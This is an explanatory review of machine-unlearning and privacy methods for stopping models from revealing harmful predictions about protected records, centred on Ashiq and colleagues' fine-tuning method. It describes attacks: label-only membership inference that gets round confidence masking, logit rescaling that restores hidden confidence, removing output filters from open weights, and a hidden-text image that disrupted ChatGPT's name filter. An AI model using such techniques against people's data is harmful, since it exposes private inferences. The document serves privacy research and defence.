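A simple way to achieve label differential privacy is randomised response, which survey researchers devised to protect people who answer sensitive questions. Before training, the provider keeps each true label with probability e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1), where K is the number of classes, and otherwise replaces it with one of the other labels at random. At ε = 2, this keeps about 45% of the labels with ten classes, but only 6.9% with a hundred.

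Ghazi and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by training in stages. They trained a model on one part of the data with randomised labels, then used its predictions to shorten the list of plausible labels for each example in the next part. Choosing at random from a shorter list leaves more labels correct. With two stages, test accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 28.7% at ε = 3 and 74.1% at ε = 8, compared with 76.4% without privacy.

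Ashiq and colleagues ran this method at ε = 2. The table shows the models' accuracy on new photos and their confidence on protected and retained records.

| Dataset and network | Test accuracy | Confidence distance, protected | Confidence distance, retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet18 | 98.8% | 0.593 | 0.579 |
| SVHN, ResNet50 | 92.2% | 0.282 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 83.4% | 0.334 | 0.366 |
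| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 7.0% | 0.203 | 0.182 |

The CIFAR-100 model was almost useless, while an ordinary model reached 78.3% accuracy. Ashiq and colleagues say their result differs from the published ones, but that they checked it over several runs with the original code. Ghazi and colleagues reported no result at ε = 2 for this dataset. Their accuracy was already low at ε = 3, and the formula shows that few true labels remain at ε = 2, so a collapse is plausible. This result is stronger evidence against using a strict privacy setting with many classes than against label privacy in general.

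On the other datasets, label privacy had a more basic problem. It lowered the model's confidence about as much on retained records as on protected ones. On CIFAR-10, average confidence was 43% on protected records and 47% on retained ones. An adversary who knew that confidence was this low on retained records could treat 43% as a strong result. Ashiq and colleagues compare the effect to temperature scaling. An adversary with the model's weights could multiply the logits to restore high confidence.

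Ashiq and colleagues also cite Wu and colleagues (2023), who argue that any model that generalises must reveal accurate labels when someone runs it on its training data. If a model can diagnose new photos, it can also diagnose the ones it was trained on. Ashiq and colleagues reply that a provider can avoid this for a chosen subset of records, which is what their own method attempts. Label differential privacy applies to the whole dataset, so it can't single out a subset.

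### Teaching the model a wrong answer

A provider that knows which records are wrong or outdated could train the model to misclassify them. Cha and colleagues (2024) developed an unlearning method that does this, and others assign random labels to the records. The insurer would then no longer get "Melanoma" for the birthmark.

But a forced answer can be just as confident as the original, and the provider does not know who will use it. Ashiq and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who is defending a doctor against a malpractice claim and would want the model to say "Benign". If the provider had forced that answer to protect the patient from an insurer, it would have given the lawyer evidence against the patient. A random wrong answer could also replace a harmless prediction with a harmful one. If the model has three classes and originally predicted "Benign Keratosis", the new answer has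 a 50% chance of being "Melanoma".

A wrong answer also reveals information about the original one. An adversary who knows that the provider forced the model to change its answer can rule out the current answer and guess among the remaining K − 1 classes. If those are equally likely, a guess succeeds with probability 1/(K − 1).

| Number of classes | Blind guess | After ruling out the forced answer | Gain |
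|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| 3 | 33.3% | 50% | 16.7 points |
| 10 | 10% | 11.1% | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 1% | 1.01% | 0.01 points |

Ashiq and colleagues say that with more than two classes, the adversary still does significantly better than random guessing. That is true for three classes but hard to defend for ten, and with a hundred the gain is negligible. Their objection is strongest for the yes-or-no decisions that matter most in lending, hiring and policing. If a model can answer only "likely to default" or "unlikely to default", deliberately replacing its answer with a different one reveals the original.

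The calculation assumes that the adversary has no other information. Suppose an insurer judges from the photo that the chance of melanoma is 60%, benign keratosis 30% and dysplastic nevus 10%. The model answers "Benign Keratosis", and the insurer knows that the provider chose this wrong answer at random. Ruling it out raises the chance that the original prediction was "Melanoma" to 0.6/0.7, or 86%. The leak can be larger than in the table when the adversary already has a strong suspicion. The adversary must also find out that the record is on the protected list. Under the threat model, that knowledge is harmless in itself, but it becomes useful if the provider uses mislabelling.

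Wrong labels can also affect predictions on other people's records. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a network represents two photos in almost the same way, forcing a wrong answer on one will also shift its answer on the other. They call two sets of records entangled when the network's representations of them overlap heavily. On CIFAR-10, randomly relabelling the most entangled photos reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 91.9% on retained photos and from 84.4% to 72.3% on the test set.

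The evidence for this explanation is mixed. SalUn, a more selective relabelling method that changes only the weights most relevant to the deleted records, left retained accuracy at almost 100% on the same photos. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) points out that Zhao and colleagues varied the choice of photos while keeping the model fixed, so other differences between the photos could have contributed. Collateral damage is a real risk of crude relabelling, and a careful method may avoid much of it, but the model would still give a confident wrong answer.

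### Whether a prediction can violate privacy

Some privacy researchers would say that deletion and differential privacy have not failed the person in the skin-photo example, because neither was meant to prevent an accurate inference from public data. For this view, Ashiq and colleagues cite an essay by Frank McSherry (2016) and *Statistical inference is not a privacy violation* by Bun and colleagues (2021). McSherry introduced differential privacy in 2006 with Cynthia Dwork, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith, who all co-wrote the 2021 piece.

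The usual argument compares what happens with and without the person's data. Suppose a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises the premiums of all smokers. A smoker who took part pays more, but would have paid the same without taking part. Their participation did not cause the increase, so the study did not violate their privacy. Preventing the harm would have required the researchers to suppress the finding. Likewise, the skin classifier can recognise melanoma without having seen the birthmark photo.

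If every unwelcome prediction counted as a breach, any useful medical model would breach the privacy of the people it diagnosed. Differential privacy avoids this by excluding general knowledge, which also gives developers a condition they can prove without foreseeing how people will use a model.

Legal scholars and philosophers have argued for giving people broader control. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2019) proposed a "right to reasonable inferences", which would require a company to justify drawing certain high-risk conclusions about someone, including by showing that its data and methods were reliable, and would let the person challenge the result. Rainer Mühlhoff (2021) argued that a prediction can violate "predictive privacy" when it uses other people's data to estimate sensitive facts about someone without their knowledge or against their will.

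Mühlhoff's idea applies well to the failure of deletion, because the harmful prediction comes mainly from other people's records, which one person cannot withdraw. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal applies to the bad record, because an insurer that had to justify its conclusion would struggle to explain why it relied on an unverified photo from a public forum. But their proposal places the duty to justify on whoever draws the inference, here the insurer, and gives the model provider no direct reason to alter the weights.

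Ashiq and colleagues do ask the provider to act. But their comparison with someone who must not act on a confidential document is imperfect, because that person still knows what the document says. The rule restricts only how they use it, which would again put the responsibility on the insurer. A better reason for changing the model is that if an insurer can run it privately, a regulator may never find out that there was an inference to review.

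Someone who asks a provider to delete their record may expect the model to stop making predictions about them. Neither unlearning nor differential privacy guarantees this, so a provider cannot honestly promise it on the basis of either method.

### Judging unlearning by its outputs

Some unlearning researchers now want to replace the retrained model as the standard. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026), Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay argue that providers should offer statistical guarantees about what a model outputs. They prefer a model that trained on someone's data but comes with a certificate that it will not reveal private information about them over one that never trained on the data but may still reveal such information.

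Their first objection to the current standard is that two models can have similar weights and behave very differently. For example, in a model that calculates a × b × x, where a is 1,000 and x is 1, changing b by 0.01 changes the output by 10. They also cite work showing that a provider could fabricate a training history that appears to show a model never used someone's data. Their argument most relevant to the skin-photo case is that retraining itself can fail, because a model may generalise well enough to produce an unwanted output without having seen the data in question.

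Ashiq and colleagues reason similarly, although the two papers favour different kinds of protection. Alkhatib and colleagues use conformal prediction as their main example. A conformal classifier returns a set of classes instead of a single answer, and the provider uses a separate batch of labelled records to decide how large the sets must be. If the provider chooses a 90% guarantee, the set will contain the true class at least 90% of the time on average.

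The standard guarantee holds for new records that resemble the ones the provider used to set the threshold, and a badly distorted photo may not resemble them. The guarantee is also an average over many people, so a method that is right 90% of the time could still fail for the applicant with the birthmark.

Open weights would also let an insurer run its own copy of the model and skip the final step, which turns the model's probabilities into a set of possible diagnoses. In the earlier worked example, the model gave melanoma a probability of 0.844, benign keratosis 0.114 and dysplastic nevus 0.042. If the provider's threshold were 0.1, the classifier would return "Melanoma or benign keratosis", which is a much weaker basis for refusing cover, but an insurer with its own copy could still read the 0.844.

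## Why hiding the output fails when the adversary has the weights

Output suppression hides the model's prediction about a protected record without changing the model. It takes less work than retraining, because the provider only has to change the code around the model. It can work while an insurer has to use the model through the provider's website, but an insurer that has downloaded the model can remove that code.

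### Ways to hide a prediction

The skin classifier turns a photo into logits, then probabilities, then a top class, and a provider can intervene at several points.

| Form of suppression | Where it sits | What the model has already computed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of records | Before the network | Nothing for this request |
| Confidence threshold | After softmax | All the probabilities |
| Rounded or noisy probabilities | After softmax | All the probabilities |
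| Label-only answer | After the choice of class | The probabilities and the top class |
| Blocklist of names, or a refusal added by a filter | Usually after some or all of the answer | Whatever the filter then hides |

A blocklist of records compares each incoming photo with the protected ones and blocks any match before the model processes it. The model would still classify a blocked photo as "Melanoma" if the photo got through.

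With a confidence threshold, the model abstains when its top probability is too low. This doesn't protect the person with the birthmark, because the model's confidence of 0.844 passes a threshold of 0.8. Even if the website hides the number, the insurer learns that the confidence was at least 0.8. A provider could also misuse abstention to turn selected people away.

Rounding changes 0.844 to 0.8, and a label-only service returns "Melanoma" with no number. A refusal replaces the answer with a message such as "I can't assess this image". Language models can also learn to refuse during training. That kind of refusal is in the weights, so deleting a line of code won't remove it, although further training may undo it.

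### An adversary who sees only labels

Suppose the insurer can upload photos to the provider's website and gets back only a label. If the label "Melanoma" is enough to refuse cover, label-only answers, rounding and noise all fail at the first query, because none of them changes the label.

An insurer that also wants to know the model's confidence can estimate it from the labels the model predicts. Researchers showed how in work on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a record was in the training data. Early attacks relied on the model's probabilities, because models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on.

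In *MemGuard*, Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019) disguised a model's probabilities by adding noise after the model had computed them. They trained their own membership classifier and searched for noise that would reduce it to guessing. They did not let the noise change the top class, because even a 1% loss of accuracy might be intolerable in finance or healthcare. That rule protects patients who rely on the model, but it also means the insurer still sees the prediction "Melanoma".

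In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) called this strategy "confidence masking" and got around it without using the probabilities. They submitted many slightly altered copies of a record and noted when the label changed. A record far from the boundary between two classes keeps its label through larger changes than one close to it, so the distance to the boundary can be used in place of confidence.

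For logistic regression, a simple model with two classes, the relationship between confidence and distance to the boundary is exact. The model computes a score s = w·x + b from the record x, and the probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + e^−s). For a record in that class, the distance to the boundary is s divided by the length of w. If that length is 2 and the record is 1 unit from the boundary, s is 2 and the probability is 0.881. An insurer that does not know the length of w can still use the distances to rank these records by confidence. Choquette-Choo and colleagues assumed that a similar relationship holds for deep networks, and their results support this.

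The table shows how often their attacks correctly identified whether a record was in the training data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The datasets contain hospital, shopping, location and census records.

| Dataset | Probabilities, no defence | Probabilities, with MemGuard | Labels only, with MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (hospital) | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchase (shopping) | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
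| Location | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Adult (census) | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

MemGuard made the older attack no better than guessing but did not change the label-only attack's score. The label-only attack used 10,000 queries per record in this test. On CIFAR-10, a more efficient version needed about 2,500 queries per photo, which cost roughly 25 cents.

*Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) found that altering confidence scores was not a feasible defence against attackers who use only the predicted labels. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) criticised MemGuard's original tests for leaving out attackers who adapt to the defence.

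Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested these attacks on models that overfit because their training sets were small, and the attacks weakened as the sets grew. *OSLO* (2024) adds that label-only attacks usually need many queries and are poor at identifying members of the training set when false alarms must be rare. The insurer has an easier task because it already has the photo and doesn't need to know whether the model was trained on it. It only needs to check whether the model still predicts "Melanoma" after small changes to the image.

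### An adversary who also sees probabilities

With probabilities, the insurer can read the model's confidence from a single query. Rounding hardly matters, since 0.8 is still a confident answer.

A blocklist can still work at this level of access, but only if it recognises altered copies. If it blocks only exact matches, the insurer can crop a few pixels from the photo and will probably get nearly the same answer. If it blocks every similar photo, it will also block other people with similar birthmarks. Name filters likewise block other people who share the name.

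### The ChatGPT name filter

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT ended the conversation when the name "David Mayer" came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza as names with the same effect, and traced the problem to a hard-coded filter on the model's output.

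The model had already generated part of its answer when the filter acted. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes ChatGPT stopping partway through a reply and erasing the text it had displayed. According to 404 Media, the error also occurred when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. That request did not contain "david mayer" in its normal order, which suggests that the filter was checking the answer.

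OpenAI did not explain individual cases, but the filter probably began with a complaint from Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely stated that he went to prison for bribery, when he had reported the bribes. His lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to make amends or face a defamation case (Fortune, 2023). According to Ars Technica, the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements.

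Turley, an American law professor, had written about ChatGPT inventing a sexual harassment scandal and citing a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* describes the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance threats. But complaints do not fully explain which names were blocked. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, said he had not asked for a block, and Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, was not blocked.

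The filter gave the people on the list only limited protection because it applied to the ChatGPT app but not to OpenAI's API, which developers use to build the company's models into their own products. Willison (2024) also noted this difference. A firm that built a background-check tool on the API would have received whatever the model generated about Hood, though it is unclear whether the model would still have repeated the bribery claim by then.

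The filter also hid true statements, including that Hood had exposed the bribery. Turley told The New York Times, in *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, that it was chilling for academics to be falsely named and then "effectively erased".

People who shared a blocked name were affected too. Ars Technica pointed out that hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer, and that a teacher with a student of that name could not use ChatGPT to sort a class list. The filter also let outsiders interrupt other people's sessions. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint lettering in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image.

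One David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester, had already suffered from a similar mistake because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias. His family said this disrupted his travel, froze financial transactions and blocked academic correspondence until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI would not say whether its block was related to him. It said a tool had flagged the name by mistake, and lifted the block in early December.

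Changing what a model has learned about someone is harder than filtering a name. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a case in which someone asked OpenAI which of their personal data it had used for training. OpenAI replied that it had no index of its training data by person. It could search for an identifier such as an email address, but would miss other mentions. It offered to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs, which would not change models it had already trained. OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* likewise says people can ask the company to remove verifiable personal data "from model outputs".

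ChatGPT falsely said that a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, had murdered two of his sons. A complaint by the privacy group noyb (2025) asked Norway's data protection authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, so that it would be accurate about him. ChatGPT stopped calling him a murderer once it could search the web, but Dawn reported noyb's view that the false information was still in the system. If so, the search results were hiding the false claim, and the model might repeat it without them.

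Hood and Holmen were victims of stories that a language model made up, with no known bad record behind either story. Their cases differ in this way from the skin-photo example, but an output filter has the same weakness in both settings.

### An adversary with the weights

If the provider publishes the skin classifier together with code that blocks the birthmark photo, the insurer can run the network without that code and read the 0.844. A threshold, rounding, noise or a label-only rule is just as easy to skip, because each applies only after the network has computed the logits. This is why Ashiq and colleagues reject masking for open-weight models.

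The output guarantees that Alkhatib and colleagues favour have the same weakness, because they hold only if people use the model solely through its inputs and outputs.

The released weights must therefore not produce the harmful prediction. Making the output look uncertain is not enough. Suppose the provider divides every number in the network's last layer by 100. In the earlier example, the logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. The probability of "Melanoma" falls from 0.844 to 0.339, and the confidence distance is only 0.006. But the insurer can multiply the logits by 100 to recover the original probabilities. If it doesn't know the number, it can try different multipliers until ordinary photos get normal levels of confidence.

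The prediction must also not be recoverable from the weights. Ashiq and colleagues say that the provider has to change the weights in a "non-invertible manner". This has to mean more than making the original numbers impossible to restore, because rounding every weight slightly would do that and the model would probably still answer "Melanoma". A large change doesn't guarantee success either, since Alkhatib and colleagues cite research showing that two networks can have very different weights and still behave identically. A proper test has to consider what an adversary can get from the new model by running it, altering it or training it further.

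No provider can make the prediction impossible to obtain, because an adversary with enough labelled skin photos could train a classifier from scratch. A more realistic goal is to release weights that give the adversary little help in getting a prediction for the protected record.

### Old copies and other models

Even a provider that changes the weights cannot recall copies of an earlier release. If it published the skin classifier in January and a protected version in April, an insurer could keep using the January version. Other websites may also host the January version, and other developers may have built their own models from it.

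An adversary who has both versions might learn even more by running them on thousands of scraped photos and looking for those on which confidence fell sharply. These drops would suggest which records the provider had protected, and the January version would supply the original predictions. A hosted service avoids the problem if the provider replaces the model for everyone and keeps the old weights private.

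The adversary could also use another company's model. When Ashiq and colleagues retrained models without the protected photos, the models generally stayed confident about those photos. Another company's skin classifier could therefore be confident about the birthmark photo without having been trained on it. But the retrained models had the same design and almost the same training data as the originals, and another company's model would probably differ more.

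Training a substitute is a familiar technique in membership inference. As Jia and colleagues explain, attackers train "shadow" classifiers to replicate the target, using data from the same distribution, and later work found that one classifier was enough. The insurer could also use the protected model to label ordinary skin photos and train its own model on the labels. A good defence keeps the protected model accurate on ordinary photos, so the substitute would learn from its labels what melanoma looks like. If the insurer did not include the birthmark photo, the substitute would probably not learn to be uncertain about it.

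### What protection by one provider is worth

The value of protecting a record in one model depends on how hard the adversary tries. An insurer looking for an excuse to refuse someone needs only one confident model, so it can keep trying models until it finds one. An indifferent insurer might download the best-known classifier, run it on thousands of photos and use no other. If that classifier is the protected version, the person with the birthmark is much safer.

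Protection also matters more when a model's answer carries authority. An insurer could defend a refusal more easily with a classifier that dermatologists trust than with one it had trained itself. If the trusted model were uncertain and the insurer's own model predicted melanoma, the applicant could use the disagreement to challenge the refusal, if they knew about it.

When most of an industry uses the same model, its provider can affect most of the industry's decisions. Credit scoring comes close to this, but scoring companies usually keep their models private, so they can withhold or correct a score without changing any weights. Changing the weights is most useful for open-weight models that many organisations use by default and update regularly.

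## Training a model to be uncertain about chosen records

Ashiq and colleagues train a finished model further to make it uncertain about the protected records. In their experiments, this made image classifiers much less confident about the chosen images, but usually lowered accuracy elsewhere. The method's mathematical guarantees are much weaker than its experimental results.

### How Algorithm 1 works

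The method, which they call Algorithm 1, starts from the trained model. The provider needs the protected records, the retained records with their labels, and a trade-off weight θ between 0 and 1. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Run the model on a few protected records and measure how far its probabilities are from an even split.
2. Run it on a batch of retained records and measure how badly it predicts their labels.
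3. Multiply the first measurement by θ and the second by 1 − θ, then add them.
4. Change every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

The first measurement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform distribution, in which every class has a probability of 1/K. For a record with probabilities p₁ to p_K, it is

KL = p₁ ln(K p₁) + … + p_K ln(K p_K)

This is zero when all the probabilities are equal and reaches its maximum, ln K, when one class has all the probability. For the distorted birthmark, with probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, it is 0.574 out of a possible 1.099. The formula does not use the record's label, so a provider can use it without knowing the right diagnosis or which answer would do harm.

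The second measurement is cross-entropy, a standard training loss equal to −ln of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is 0.105 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.303 if it is 0.1. The full quantity to minimise is

θ × (sum of KL over protected records) + (1 − θ) × (sum of cross-entropy over retained records)

If the provider could adjust the logits for the birthmark photo directly, one gradient descent step of size 1 on the KL divergence would change them from 4, 2 and 1 to about 3.70, 2.19 and 1.11, and the probability of "Melanoma" would fall from 0.844 to 0.772. In practice, the provider has to adjust the weights, which the model uses for every photo, so the step also shifts its answers about other people. Training on the retained records counteracts this.

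Computing the changes for retained images also took 99% of the time when Ashiq and colleagues ran the method for a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. They used batches of 10 protected and 128 retained images, and ran the method for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, after 200 epochs of original training. A provider that no longer has its training data could not run Algorithm 1 in this form.

### What "Pareto optimal" means here

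A model that is uncertain about everything is easy to make. Most classifiers compute their logits in a last layer that multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants. If the provider sets these weights and constants to zero, every logit is zero and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. This uniform model is useless as a classifier, but it shows that the uncertainty loss can reach zero.

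A model is Pareto optimal if no other choice of weights would lower one of the two losses without raising the other. Ashiq and colleagues prove that any model whose weights minimise the combined loss is Pareto optimal. If other weights gave the same loss on retained records and a lower loss on protected records, their combined loss would also be lower, so the original weights could not have minimised it.

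A Pareto optimal model can be highly accurate and still confident about the birthmark, as long as making it more uncertain would reduce its accuracy. The balance between accuracy and uncertainty depends on θ. Training a neural network also tends to find weights that are best only among similar weights, and the proof then covers only those alternatives. With large networks, the provider has to stop training before it settles, so the released model may not be Pareto optimal even among similar models.

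A provider could instead set the lowest accuracy it will accept and reduce confidence as far as possible within that limit. Ashiq and colleagues mention this as future work. It may suit providers better because a limit such as "lose at most one point of accuracy" is easier to justify than a value of θ.

### How little the uncertainty bound guarantees

Ashiq and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the model's probabilities can be from an even split. They compare the best possible model with the uniform one. Suppose there are N retained records. The uniform model has an uncertainty loss of zero, and its cross-entropy on each retained record is −ln(1/K), or ln K. Its combined loss is therefore (1 − θ) N ln K. The best model cannot have a higher combined loss, so

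θ × (uncertainty loss) + (1 − θ) × (retained loss) ≤ (1 − θ) N ln K

The retained loss is never negative, so the inequality still holds without it. Dividing by θ gives

uncertainty loss ≤ ((1 − θ)/θ) N ln K

A standard result called Pinsker's inequality implies that no probability can differ from 1/K by more than the square root of twice the KL divergence. The final bound is

largest deviation ≤ √(2 × ((1 − θ)/θ) × N ln K)

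CIFAR-10 normally has 50,000 training images, so protecting 100 leaves 49,900. With ten classes and θ = 0.75, the formula allows a deviation of about 277. A probability cannot differ from 1/10 by more than 0.9, so the bound is true but rules nothing out. (Ashiq and colleagues describe a 70–30 split between training and test data, which would leave 41,900 retained images and a bound of about 254.)

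Guaranteeing a deviation of at most 0.1 with 49,900 retained images would require 1 − θ to be about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Training would then barely reward the model for classifying any particular retained image correctly.

The bound is weak because it compares the trained model with the uniform model, which has learned nothing. It allows the loss on the 100 protected images to include an amount equal to the uniform model's entire loss on the other 49,900, so it gets weaker as the dataset grows. Using average losses instead of sums would remove N, but at θ = 0.75 the limit for a typical protected image would still be 1.24.

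Ashiq and colleagues note that a θ large enough to satisfy the bound guarantees uncertainty, but a smaller θ can also produce it. In their experiments, models became fairly uncertain at θ = 0.75. Because this result is experimental, a provider would have to measure uncertainty again for each new model.

A separate theorem limits how much the loss on retained records can rise. The limit grows with θ, the permitted size of the weights and the strength of the penalty on large weights. Ashiq and colleagues checked it on logistic regression with MNIST digits. As θ approached 1, the loss rose by 1.678 and the limit was 3.374, which is reasonably close for a simple model. The formula depends on smoothness constants that are hard to measure for a large network, and it limits the loss, which does not translate directly into accuracy.

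### Results on image classifiers

In the main experiments, the protected records were 100 ordinary training images, and θ was 0.75. None of the images were damaged like the birthmark photo. The table includes vision transformers (ViT), a newer type of network that processes an image as a series of patches. ViT-S has about 20 million weights and ViT-B about 80 million.

| Dataset and network | Confidence distance, before | After | Test accuracy, before | After |
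|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet18 | 0.877 | 0.070 | 98.1% | 99.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet50 | 0.980 | 0.280 | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.898 | 0.377 | 95.3% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 0.900 | 0.270 | 95.2% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 0.902 | 0.298 | 78.3% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-S | 0.942 | 0.036 | 90.1% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B | 0.972 | 0.074 | 91.2% | 88.6% |
| TinyImageNet, ViT-S | 0.698 | 0.057 | 84.4% | 81.4% |
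| TinyImageNet, ViT-B | 0.822 | 0.037 | 91.7% | 88.3% |

The ResNet50's average confidence on the protected images fell from about 100% to 37% for CIFAR-10 and from 91% to 31% for CIFAR-100. The vision transformers did much better, with average confidence below 9% in all four tests.

The abstract describes the loss of accuracy as "marginal". That is fair for SVHN, where the tables show drops of 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points (the text gives them as 0.01% and 0.04%), but not for CIFAR. The ResNet50's error rate on CIFAR-10 more than doubled, from 4.8% to 10.0%, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 12.8 points. The vision transformers lost between 2.6 and 5.0 points. The abstract also reports uncertainty at least three times stronger than before, but the ResNet18's confidence distance on CIFAR-10 fell only by a factor of 2.4.

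The gain in accuracy on MNIST probably comes mostly from extra training rather than from making the model uncertain. The original model had trained for only two epochs, and Algorithm 1 then trained it for up to 100 more on the retained images.

Ashiq and colleagues loaded SVHN with 100 classes, one for each pair of digits, instead of the usual ten, one for each digit. This raises the maximum distance from 0.9 to 0.99, so the SVHN distance of 0.980 is possible.

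The distances behind these averages could differ greatly between images. With an average distance of 0.270, for example, 70 images could be at zero and 30 still at 0.9, which would leave 30 people with no protection. The paper plots individual probabilities for only five images, so readers can't tell whether this happened. It reports repeated runs only for SVHN, where the distance varied little (0.276 ± 0.004 over three runs).

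### When to stop training

On large networks, the provider has to stop Algorithm 1 at the right moment. The table follows one run of the ResNet50 on CIFAR-10.

| Epochs of Algorithm 1 | Confidence distance | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.899 | 95.2% |
| 10 | 0.593 | 66.4% |
| 20 | 0.176 | 75.0% |
| 30 | 0.131 | 85.3% |
| 40 | 0.231 | 88.7% |
| 50 | 0.394 | 91.1% |
| 100 | 0.665 | 94.0% |

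The model quickly became uncertain about the protected images and lost much of its accuracy. As its accuracy recovered, it became confident about those images again. A provider that trained the model to the end would have released one with an average confidence of 77% on the protected images.

Ashiq and colleagues explain this by the size of the two losses. At the start the model is accurate but confident about the protected images, so the uncertainty loss dominates and training quickly reduces it. Once that loss is small and the loss on the retained images is large, the retained loss dominates. They suggest that the two goals conflict more in large networks, because directions in a high-dimensional space tend to be nearly at right angles. But small steps at right angles do not undo each other, so the two goals would have to pull in opposite directions to produce this pattern. Ashiq and colleagues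 leave a formal explanation to future work.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers saved the first model with a confidence distance below 0.42 and accuracy above 87% on retained images, then replaced it if a later model met both conditions with a lower distance. The model at epoch 30 met both, with 88.8% accuracy on retained images and a distance of 0.131. The main results report a much higher distance of 0.270, presumably from a different run.

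A much smaller network, ResNet8, did not have this difficulty. Over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, its confidence distance fell from 0.883 to 0.245, and its test accuracy went from 90.8% to 90.9%. Both final figures are slightly better than in the main ResNet50 result, although the ResNet50 started with a higher accuracy. This suggests that size is not always an advantage, although Ashiq and colleagues say their method works best on large models with early stopping.

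A model can also be too small for Algorithm 1 to work. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, the algorithm barely lowered the confidence distance of a logistic regression model, from 0.775 to 0.770. It lowered the confidence distance of a two-layer network from 0.900 to 0.039, though the network's test accuracy fell from 88.4% to 80.3%.

### Choosing θ

A higher θ should make a model more uncertain about protected records and less accurate on the rest. In single runs of the ResNet50, this was broadly true on CIFAR-10 but much less so on CIFAR-100.

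| θ | CIFAR-10, confidence distance | CIFAR-10, test accuracy | CIFAR-100, confidence distance | CIFAR-100, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.616 | 94.1% | 0.353 | 77.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.586 | 93.8% | 0.252 | 77.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 85.7% | 0.301 | 77.1% |
| 0.75 | 0.270 | 90.0% | 0.298 | 65.5% |
| 0.85 | 0.108 | 56.0% | 0.138 | 20.6% |
| 0.95 | 0.168 | 10.4% | 0.019 | 30.3% |

Ashiq and colleagues recommend a θ of about 0.75, because accuracy collapses above it. On CIFAR-100, however, a θ of 0.25 gave a lower confidence distance than 0.75 and lowered accuracy by less than one point, so most of the 12.8-point loss in the main results was avoidable. The results also vary irregularly with θ, which suggests that chance and the stopping point matter about as much as θ does. A provider should therefore try several values rather than adopt 0.75.

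The table leaves out θ = 0, where the model trains only on retained images, because the published figures look like copying errors. The CIFAR-100 row gives a test accuracy of 92.2%, although the original network scored 78.3%. All three numbers in that row match those for a logistic regression model on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 row has the same test accuracy and confidence distance as another MNIST model.

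### More records, similar images and new records

A widely used model might receive far more than 100 requests for protection. When Ashiq and colleagues protected 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the ResNet50 performed well, with a confidence distance of 0.176 and a test accuracy of 89.5%. On CIFAR-100, the distance rose steadily with the number of protected images, from 0.298 for 100 to 0.613 for 5,000. With 5,000 protected, average confidence on those images was 62%.

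A model made uncertain about one person's birthmark should still accurately diagnose someone else with a similar one. Ashiq and colleagues tested whether uncertainty spreads to similar images by finding the test image closest in pixel values to each protected one. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet50's accuracy on these neighbours fell from 96% to 90%, and its average confidence distance fell from 0.884 to 0.700. The altered model's results on the whole test set were almost the same, at 90.0% and 0.701. The damage was therefore general, and the model did no worse on the neighbours than on other images. CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern, with 66% accuracy on neighbours and 65.5% overall.

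Pixel distance is a crude measure of similarity, though. Two photos of the same birthmark in different light can be far apart, while two photos with similar backgrounds can be close. The test does not show what happens to images that the network treats as similar.

For records outside the training data, Ashiq and colleagues first trained the model on the new images and then ran Algorithm 1. On CIFAR-10, the distance was 0.270 when all the protected images came from the training data and 0.390 when half came from the test set, with a test accuracy of 86.7% in the second case. On CIFAR-100, the same change lowered the distance to 0.221. These results suggest that the provider could protect the birthmark photo even if it was never in the training data. But the new images were ordinary test photos and never made up more than half of the protected set.

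### Two methods that use random labels

Ashiq and colleagues compared Algorithm 1 with the simpler approach of training on random labels. For each protected image, the provider makes many slightly altered copies, gives each copy a random label and retrains the model on the copies and the retained images. If the labels are evenly spread, the average cross-entropy on the copies is lowest when the model gives every class the same probability. A model that cannot memorise each copy separately should therefore learn to be uncertain about images like the protected one.

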